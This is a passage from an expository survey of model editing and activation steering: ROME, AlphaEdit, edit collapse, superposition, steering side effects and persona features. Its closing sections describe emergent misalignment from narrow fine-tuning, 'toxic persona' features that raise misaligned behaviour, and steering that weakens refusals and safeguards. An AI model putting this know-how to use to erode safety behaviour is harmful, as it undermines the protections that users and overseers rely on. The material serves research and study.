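ROME is clearly the best of these. But each score only compares the probabilities of two answers, the true one and the inserted one. If an edit also makes "Paris" more likely for another Seattle building, the score doesn't change until "Paris" becomes more likely than "Seattle".

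An edit is more likely to affect other facts about the same subject than facts about neighbouring subjects. A model processes text from left to right, so the key at the last token of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the tower's location, height or architect. The whole change r reaches all of these facts, and only the second term in step 2 limits the damage. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, it generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this essence drift.

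### Confining an edit to a null space

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) is designed to eliminate the leak instead of minimising it. The method puts the keys of the facts to be preserved into a matrix K₀ and allows only updates Δ that satisfy ΔK₀ = 0. Such updates can respond only to directions in the null space of K₀.

In the example, the only direction perpendicular to k′ = (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, −0.6). An update along this direction doesn't change the output for k′, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. But the direction's dot product with k\* is only 0.8, so the update must be 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as large to produce the full change at k\*. ROME's formula approaches this update as the weight of k′ in C grows without limit.

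The larger update affects any key outside the protected set. The original update would have changed a third subject with the key (0.8, −0.6) by 80% of r, while this one changes it by 125%. The more alike the keys of the edited and protected subjects are, the larger the update has to be. If k′ were (0.96, 0.28), the update would have to be 3.6 times as large as the original, and if k\* pointed in the same direction as k′, no update could change one subject without the other.

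This example has an exact null space because it has only one protected key in two dimensions. Fang and colleagues protect keys from 100,000 facts, and in Llama 3 8B a key has only 14,336 entries. With so many slightly different keys, at least a few will vary along almost any direction. The eigenvalues of K₀K₀ᵀ, which measure how much the keys extend along each direction, therefore get close to zero but rarely reach it. Fang and colleagues treat every direction with an eigenvalue of up to 0.01 as part of the null space, so each edit can slightly disturb the protected facts, and a larger update disturbs them more. The method does not guarantee that facts outside the sample are preserved.

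### Causal tracing does not show which layer to edit

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as confirmation that facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

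Edits did not work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects, even though tracing is meant to find where the model stores a fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

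There was little variation to explain, since the average edit achieved more than 96% of the possible rise at every tested layer except the last. Most of the 94.7% may reflect the difference between the last layer and the others. But tracing was no more useful when Hase and colleagues scored reworded prompts or neighbouring subjects. They also tried three other editing methods and four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points in any combination.

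Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Causal tracing still helped find the right token, since ROME works best at the end of the subject's name. But a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact before, and the same caution applies to testing a supposed keystone component by editing it.

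### Facts that should change together

Some changes to other facts are desirable. If the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome, it is also in Italy. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a benchmark, RippleEdits, that tests whether an edit spreads to the facts it should change and stops before the others. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists its six kinds of test, which examples make easier to follow:

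- **Logical generalisation:** if an edit makes Ann the sister of Tom, Tom must become a sibling of Ann.
- **Two-step questions that start from the edited fact:** the country of the city where the Eiffel Tower stands is now Italy.
- **Two-step questions that lead to the edited subject:** the best-known tower by Gustave Eiffel's company is now in Rome.
- **Other names for the subject:** the "Iron Lady" is in Rome too.
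- **Preservation:** giving Tom a new sister should not remove his brother.
- **Other facts about the subject:** the tower's height stays the same.

The editing methods in the original study often failed to make the related changes. A baseline that leaves the weights alone and states the new fact in the prompt did best. According to *RIPPLECOT*, models do worst on the two-step questions, and accuracy falls further as the number of steps rises. *ChainEdit* (2025) instead calls logical generalisation the hardest category.

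ROME's formula helps to explain the failures, because an edit's effect on another fact depends on how similar the two facts' keys are, not on whether one fact implies the other. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, because the second sentence starts from a different subject. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) similarly attributes unwanted side effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal representations. An edit can therefore change what the model says about an unrelated building with a similar key and fail to update a fact that follows directly from the new one.

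### Why one edit can ruin a model

*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) reports a much worse side effect. It tested ROME on CounterFact, making each edit to a fresh copy of the original model and measuring perplexity. In each of the three models tested, including Llama 2 7B, some single edits pushed perplexity above 1,000.

Later work traced these collapses to an inconsistency in ROME's code. As *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) explains, a subject can have two keys: k\*, the average over several random openings, and the key from the plain prompt, here k₀. The code mixed the two:

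Δ = r (k\*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k₀)

Usually the two keys are similar enough that the difference hardly matters. If C is the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and k₀ = (0.95, 0.31), the denominator is 0.95 and the update is about 5% too large. But if k₀ = (0.02, 1.00), the denominator is 0.02 and the update is 50 times too large.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that the two keys do differ sharply in the cases that collapse. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the plain prompt in these cases starts with the subject, so k₀ comes from the first token. A model's first token often carries massive activations and serves as an attention sink, which probably explains why its key is unusual. Llama 2 7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B did not collapse under the edits that made the two older models collapse, because their prompts always start with a special token. When the researchers removed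 that token, all three collapsed as well.

The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the same key throughout, so the denominator can't come close to zero by accident. But by the leakage formula, a corrected edit would change the output at k₀ = (0.02, 1.00) by only 2% of r. The correction prevents the damage, but the edit should have almost no effect when the prompt begins with the subject.

### Damage from repeated edits

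Leaks that are harmless on their own can add up over many edits. Suppose each of 2,000 equal-sized edits leaks 1% of its change into the same unrelated fact. The leaks add up to about 0.01 × √2000 ≈ 0.45 times the size of one edit if they point in unrelated directions, and 0.01 × 2000 = 20 times if they all point the same way.

*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) measured performance on general tasks as edits accumulated in GPT-2 XL and 7-billion-parameter Llama models. It tested four editing methods, including ROME and its successor MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. The paper also proposes a remedy, RECT, which keeps only part of each update.

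Fang and colleagues compared these methods on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits, made in 20 batches of 100. The last column comes from a separate run on zsRE, a question-answering dataset scored by whether the model predicts the right answer.

| Method | New fact preferred | Reworded prompt | Neighbours still right | Right answers, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% | 37.0% |
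| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 2.0% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% | 34.6% |
| RECT | 66.1% | 63.6% | 61.4% | 86.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% | 94.5% |

The first three columns compare two answers, so a model that produces nonsense would score about 50% on each. ROME's 2.0% on zsRE shows that the model has lost nearly everything, so its 64.4% is not evidence of partial success. AlphaEdit does far better on new facts, but its score on neighbours fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, more than half of the way to chance, so the projection did not protect the subjects closest to the edited ones.

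AlphaEdit protected general abilities better than older methods. On six language tasks, Llama 3 8B kept its original scores after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits, while the older methods brought its scores close to zero by about 2,000 edits.

### Success rates under realistic questions

High success rates also depend on lenient tests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and used editing to try to correct a model's wrong answers. Single edits to the chat version of Llama 2 7B succeeded 38.5% of the time on average across six methods, compared with about 96% in earlier tests.

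To find the reason, they varied the test conditions for 3,000 questions on Llama 3 8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. Their version of ROME uses the corrected keys, and WISE stores edits in a separate memory.

| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% | 83.8% |
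| Model continues from its own output | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% | 59.2% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 10.8% |

The usual test relies on teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the software feeds the model the correct answer along with the question, so an early mistake does not carry over to later tokens, just as in a perplexity test. The test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partly correct outputs.

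Scores for ROME, MEMIT and WISE drop most when the model generates text until it stops on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that the day "ends at noon on April 2nd". Part of this drop may come from a general tendency to ramble that predates the edit, so the earlier rows are better evidence that the model had not fully learned the new fact. Under the strictest conditions, ROME scored less than three points higher than simple fine-tuning.

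Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits, one after another, on three models. With ROME, each model ended up getting 0.1% of the new answers right, and with MEMIT at most 0.2%. With fine-tuning, the models got 40.5% right on average but lost most of their unrelated knowledge, scoring between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions. With GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, they kept their unrelated answers but got only about 2% of the new ones right. The average success rate without fine-tuning is below 3%. The paper reports it as 9.3%, but its table shows that this figure includes fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

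MEMIT did best when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, though its success rate was still below 30%.

### Longer sequences of edits

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed most of the original scores at 2,000 edits and then extended the test to 10,000. The table shows how often each model preferred the new fact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
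|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

At 5,000 edits, all four models are at chance, and their scores on neighbouring subjects are also close to 50%. GPT-J recovers at 10,000 edits, which is strange because more edits should not restore ones the model has lost. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. A faulty measurement at 5,000 edits would also explain it, so the point at which AlphaEdit breaks down is uncertain.

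Llama 3 8B declined more gradually on other tests. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. XSTest measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous. The model's score on that test was stable until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply, even though none of the edits concerned refusals.

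AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but not on Gemma-2-2B, where only 45.3% of the edits succeeded. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is Gemma's extra normalisation step after each MLP, which rescales the change that the edit was supposed to add. AlphaEdit also appeared to fail on Phi-3, but in their test even the unedited model gave "Paris" and "Berlin" nearly equal probabilities. A working model should strongly favour "Paris" as the capital of France, so the apparent failure may come from the test set-up. They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text, and could not determine whether the editing or the released code caused this.

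*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit break down earlier, after only 2,000 edits, and that inserting facts as one batch preserves a model's abilities better than inserting them in sequence. The number of separate updates may matter as much as the number of facts, which would make it hard to compare results from papers that use different batch sizes.

Several newer methods are designed for longer sequences of edits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, split each weight matrix into singular directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. They found that general abilities depend mainly on the strongest directions and that the collapse closely tracks damage to them. They report that their method, REVIVE, which protects these directions, largely preserves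 general abilities for up to 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and also reports success at 20,000 edits, while AlphaEdit and other methods often lose the earliest edits or stop producing sensible text. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) studies a normalisation step that keeps successive updates small and nearly perpendicular to one another. Removing this step caused immediate collapse.

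These results suggest that the collapse at a few thousand edits is not a fixed limit, but most come from the methods' own developers. Repeated edits to the same subject are harder because the facts share nearly the same key. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a method for such edits, RoSE, and tests whether the edited model can still use the new facts when it follows instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40.

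## Why changing one feature or neuron alters unrelated behaviour

Editing one fact also affects another when the two have similar keys, and ROME's formula gives the size of the effect. Steering a feature or scaling a neuron can also change behaviour that looks unrelated, and these side effects are harder to predict. They have at least three causes: the directions of different features overlap, several circuits use the same component, and a component's label often describes only part of its role.

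### Overlapping directions

Suppose u and v are unit vectors for two features in the residual stream. The strength of v is its dot product with the activation h, so adding 10 units of u changes that strength to

v·(h + 10u) = v·h + 10(u·v)

Suppose an edit adds 10 units along one feature's direction, and the cosine between that direction and a second feature's direction is 0.2. The edit then also raises the second feature by 2 units. If the second feature started at 0 and later layers respond to it above 1.5, they now respond even though the text has nothing to do with that feature.

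Superposition makes some overlap unavoidable, because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions. Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

When each feature was rarely active, a network with two dimensions could store five features, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. When one feature is active at a strength of 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, which are the cosines of the angles between their directions. A bias of −0.31 cancels the positive readings and ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, so the overlap does little harm in normal use. But if a researcher adds 10 units of one feature, its neighbours read 3.1. The bias still subtracts only 0.31, which leaves them at 2.8,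 nearly three times the normal strength of an active feature.

Random directions overlap less in large models because there are more dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so adding 10 units along one shifts the activation along the other by only about 0.16. A cosine of 0.2 would almost never arise by chance. Crowding alone should therefore cause many small changes to other features, while the large changes come from pairs of features that training placed close together.

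In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) measured how steering along one feature affects predictions related to another in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They chose 660 target features from sparse autoencoders and paired each with features whose descriptions were unrelated to it. They then steered along the unrelated feature and checked whether the model's next-token predictions shifted towards words linked to the target. The shift was larger for pairs with higher cosine similarity, even after they controlled for similarity between the descriptions.

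When Gong and colleagues steered with gradients computed from the unrelated feature's typical words, the effect was about ten times as large but hardly depended on the cosine, so overlap was not the only way to produce an effect. Some "unrelated" pairs may also be related in ways the descriptions miss. Gong and colleagues had two language models look for a hidden connection in each of the 459,229 overlapping pairs that occur in both small models. In 27.7% of the pairs, at least one of the two language models found a plausible connection.

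A single neuron can also connect strongly to many features. Gong and colleagues counted these features for each neuron, after merging features with similar descriptions. More than a third of the strongly connected neurons were linked to only one or two features, but a few "super-neurons" were linked to over 500. Amplifying a super-neuron changed the output far more than amplifying other neurons, but masking a super-neuron changed it less than masking neurons with fewer connections.

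Masking a super-neuron may have less effect than amplifying it because masking removes only the neuron's current activation, while amplification has no such limit. If the activation is 0.1, masking changes it by 0.1, but raising it to 10 changes it by 9.9, which affects hundreds of features at once. Self-repair could also hide part of the effect of masking. Super-neurons therefore differ from keystone neurons, which a model cannot lose without failing. Gong and colleagues tested single neurons only in the two small models, which have less room for features, so super-neurons may be rarer or weaker in large models.

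### Side effects across 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the cosine between two steering directions predicts how much steering one behaviour changes the other, as it would if overlap were the whole explanation. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 67 behaviours such as concision, thoroughness and refusal. They built a direction for each behaviour from a difference of averages and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed their intended behaviour. They steered with each at five strengths across the widest range in which the text did not break down. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours.

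Steering caused a significant side effect in 33% to 50% of the pairs, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007.

The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of five alternative measures explained 23%. The cosine predicts poorly partly because it is the same in both directions, while side effects may not be. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect in each direction, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

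A single axis, running from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. For example, steering a model towards initiative also produces deeper explanations and less concise answers. The axis reflects more than answer length, which accounted for at most 19% of the side effects. The strongest axis in the same judging model's scores for unsteered answers explained only 8.6% to 10% of the variation, which is evidence against the pattern coming from the judge's own habits. About half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed the main axis, so it does not account for them.

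Ong and colleagues made better predictions by modelling how steering at one layer changes the next few layers. They fitted this model on unsteered text and used probes to estimate the resulting change in each behaviour. When the method predicted a large side effect, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases. This suggests that much of a side effect arises in the computation after the steered layer.

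### One representation with many uses

An edited direction can overlap with no other feature and still change several behaviours, because several later circuits may read it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives the clearest evidence. The researchers looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they averaged the effect of small changes in the residual stream on the final layer over a thousand texts:

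J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying J by the matrix that produces the token scores gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. At any position, only about 25 of these directions are active above chance. The researchers call the part of the activation made up of these active directions the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model then gave the correct answers for China, so different circuits must have used the same representation. An edit meant to change only the capital would therefore also change the language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 76 of 192 trials,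 or 101 when its strength was doubled. It often failed where the original concept had been only weakly present.

The team also removed much of the J-space at once. At each token, they deleted the ten strongest directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. This changed ordinary next-word predictions much less than it changed answers that required two steps of reasoning.

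| Task | Sonnet 4.5 after the heaviest removal |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge, finding answers in a passage, judging sentiment, judging grammar, picking the odd one out | Close to its normal score |
| Two-step reasoning | Close to zero |
| Summarising, translating, writing sonnets, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, answering trivia without options | Well below intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model |

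The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because it could read intermediate results from its own text. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts among the things that do not need the J-space. The trivia result complicates this, because the model could still pick a fact from a list but was much worse at producing one.

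Translation and summarising suffered along with sonnet writing, so the J-space is not specific to verse. It does seem to hold planned rhymes, however. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the line ended in "morning light". The edit also changed the preceding word from "coming" to "morning", and the couplet still rhymed, unlike when "green" was injected into Haiku's poems. This is a single published example, and the researchers chose a replacement that already rhymed with "night".

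A small set of attention heads that copy the J-space's contents between positions is closer to a single fixed component than the J-space itself, because the deleted directions differ from token to token. Silencing the top 1% of heads in the relevant layers, ranked by how strongly and faithfully they copy J-space directions, changed the most likely next token at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In another experiment, the researchers inserted a concept into the activations and asked the model what it noticed. With these heads silenced, the model named the concept in 9% of trials, down from 54%, while silencing random heads caused no drop.

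### Labels that describe part of a role

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, which can be misleading. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on 100 texts about gender bias and 1 on 100,000 texts about other kinds of unfairness. Anyone reading only the top examples would call it a gender-bias feature, although it is active on a thousand times as many other texts. Even a label that covered every activating text would not describe what the feature makes the model do.

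Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured this gap with 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The team steered each feature at factors from −20 to 20. Scores on general knowledge and biomedical questions stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The table shows changes between −5 and 5.

| Feature amplified | Change its label suggests | Change outside its label |
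|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender-bias score moves (rose 10%) | Age-bias score rose 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers rose 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose 21.6% |
| Immigration | Anti-immigration answers moved by 3.9% | Not reported here |

The abortion feature changed answers about immigration more than the immigration feature did, even though the abortion feature does not appear to be active in texts about immigration. Amplifying the feature labelled as "awareness" of gender bias increased biased answers, although one might expect from the label that it would reduce them. Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives had welcome off-target effects, lowering bias scores in nine categories.

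The bias and politics tests were all multiple choice, and the team estimated each probability from only ten samples per question, so small differences may be noise. In a limited comparison, they also found that instructions in the prompt had off-target effects comparable to those of steering. The spread from abortion to immigration may therefore come partly from the model's general association between the two views, and any method of pushing the model towards one could bring out the other.

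A feature's effects can be a better guide to steering than its label. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) introduces a method that measures which features change in a steered model's text, then learns to construct vectors that raise a chosen feature while changing others as little as possible.

A label can also reflect the task that researchers used to find a component. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each and, for each model, kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always got wrong. For each MLP neuron, they calculated its share of the layer's output while the model wrote the answer itself:

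share = ‖vector the neuron adds‖ / ‖vector the whole MLP adds‖

A linear classifier was trained to recognise false answers from these shares, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They make up between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 0.02 per thousand, or about nine neurons.

On new trivia questions, classifiers that used H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-Neuron classifiers usually also worked on questions about things that do not exist, but for Llama-3.1-8B they were right 43.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

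Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally increased four kinds of over-compliance: accepting a false premise, believing misleading information in the prompt, abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and following harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons make the model more likely to give people what they ask for, and that making up an answer is one case of this.

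The effect is moderate, with average slopes of 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, compliance rose by about 9 and 7 points between switching the neurons off and tripling their activations. The rise was not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, agreement with objecting users increased and then declined. The main scaling results also cover only the selected neurons, so it is unclear what effect scaling the same number of random neurons would have. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing H-Neurons is not enough to control hallucination without making a model less helpful.

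### Directions for a persona

Some directions affect so many behaviours that researchers describe them as personas. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. An automated procedure takes a written description of a trait, collects contrasting answers, and builds a steering vector from them in the same way as a style vector. Developers can also monitor the vector to see whether further training is changing a model's character.

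Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies several features for misaligned personas that become active after such training. The feature for a "toxic persona" had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it increased misaligned behaviour, and suppressing it had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, could also reverse the misalignment.

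Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same two-way control in four open-weight models. Steering single features raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62%, and returned misaligned models almost to their original rate. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text related to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests why one feature can affect so many behaviours. Villains in stories tend to lie, threaten and manipulate, so a model that represents the kind of character speaking can predict all of these at once. However, the search does not prove that these stories created the features.

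The direction probably exists before the harmful training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model has been trained and compares them with random sets of the same size. It also includes a test that separates persona from style, which earlier work on activations had found entangled. Examples of a writing style often share a kind of speaker too, so a steering vector built from them could change the model's conduct as well as its prose.

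Safeguards can also rest on a few components, so an edit made for another purpose may weaken them. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measured how five steering methods changed safety-related behaviours they did not target. Of 990 measured changes in three models, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. When the researchers squared each change to give large ones more weight, harmful changes made up 84.3% of the total. If every change counts equally in that total, a typical harmful change was almost twice as large as a typical beneficial one.

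A common precaution is to check that a steering direction has a low cosine similarity with the model's refusal direction. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal, so a low value is not evidence that steering will leave refusals intact. Strengthening refusal can also impair other abilities. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that amplifying features linked to refusal lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks.

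### How narrow an edit is at moderate strength

Many edits appear to have narrow effects when they are moderate. All 29 features in Anthropic's evaluation had a steering range that left general knowledge largely unaffected. Between half and two thirds of the pairs that Ong and colleagues tested showed no significant side effect, and steering Gemma-3-4B's detection of harmful intent changed only nine other behaviours. Even edits to the J-space can be narrow. When the Anthropic researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there while Sonnet 4.5 worked on a Spanish passage, the model called the language French but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

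Neurons can also have narrow effects. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) tested three models that recognise emotions in speech. Amplifying the neurons for one emotion improved recognition of that emotion by about two or three percentage points and left recognition of the others largely unchanged on average. Stronger amplification also modestly changed recognition of other emotions, which the paper attributes to later computation that the emotions share.

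Thresholds could explain this pattern. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.2 and the second has an activation threshold of 1.5, adding 5 units of the first raises the second by 1, which is too little to activate it, but adding 10 units raises it by 2, which is enough. Thresholds seem to matter less for whole behaviours, since Ong and colleagues found that most side effects grew roughly in proportion to steering strength. Halving the strength would then halve both the side effect and the intended effect, so the edit would be weaker but no more selective.

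Whether moderate edits appear narrow also depends on what researchers measure. The 13% rise in age bias occurred within the range of edits that seemed to leave general knowledge intact. Ong and colleagues could not detect side effects smaller than about 0.10 to 0.12 points, so some pairs without a significant effect may still have a small one. An unchanged average can also hide a gain on one emotion and a loss on another.

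How much amplifying one language's neurons appears to affect other languages depends on the test. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) amplified the neurons for one language at a time in six models and tested the models in that language and in others. On one set of questions, accuracy in the other languages changed by about one percentage point at most. On XWinograd, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, accuracy in the other languages fell by 3.4 to 7.2 points, while accuracy in the amplified language changed by at most 1.3 points.
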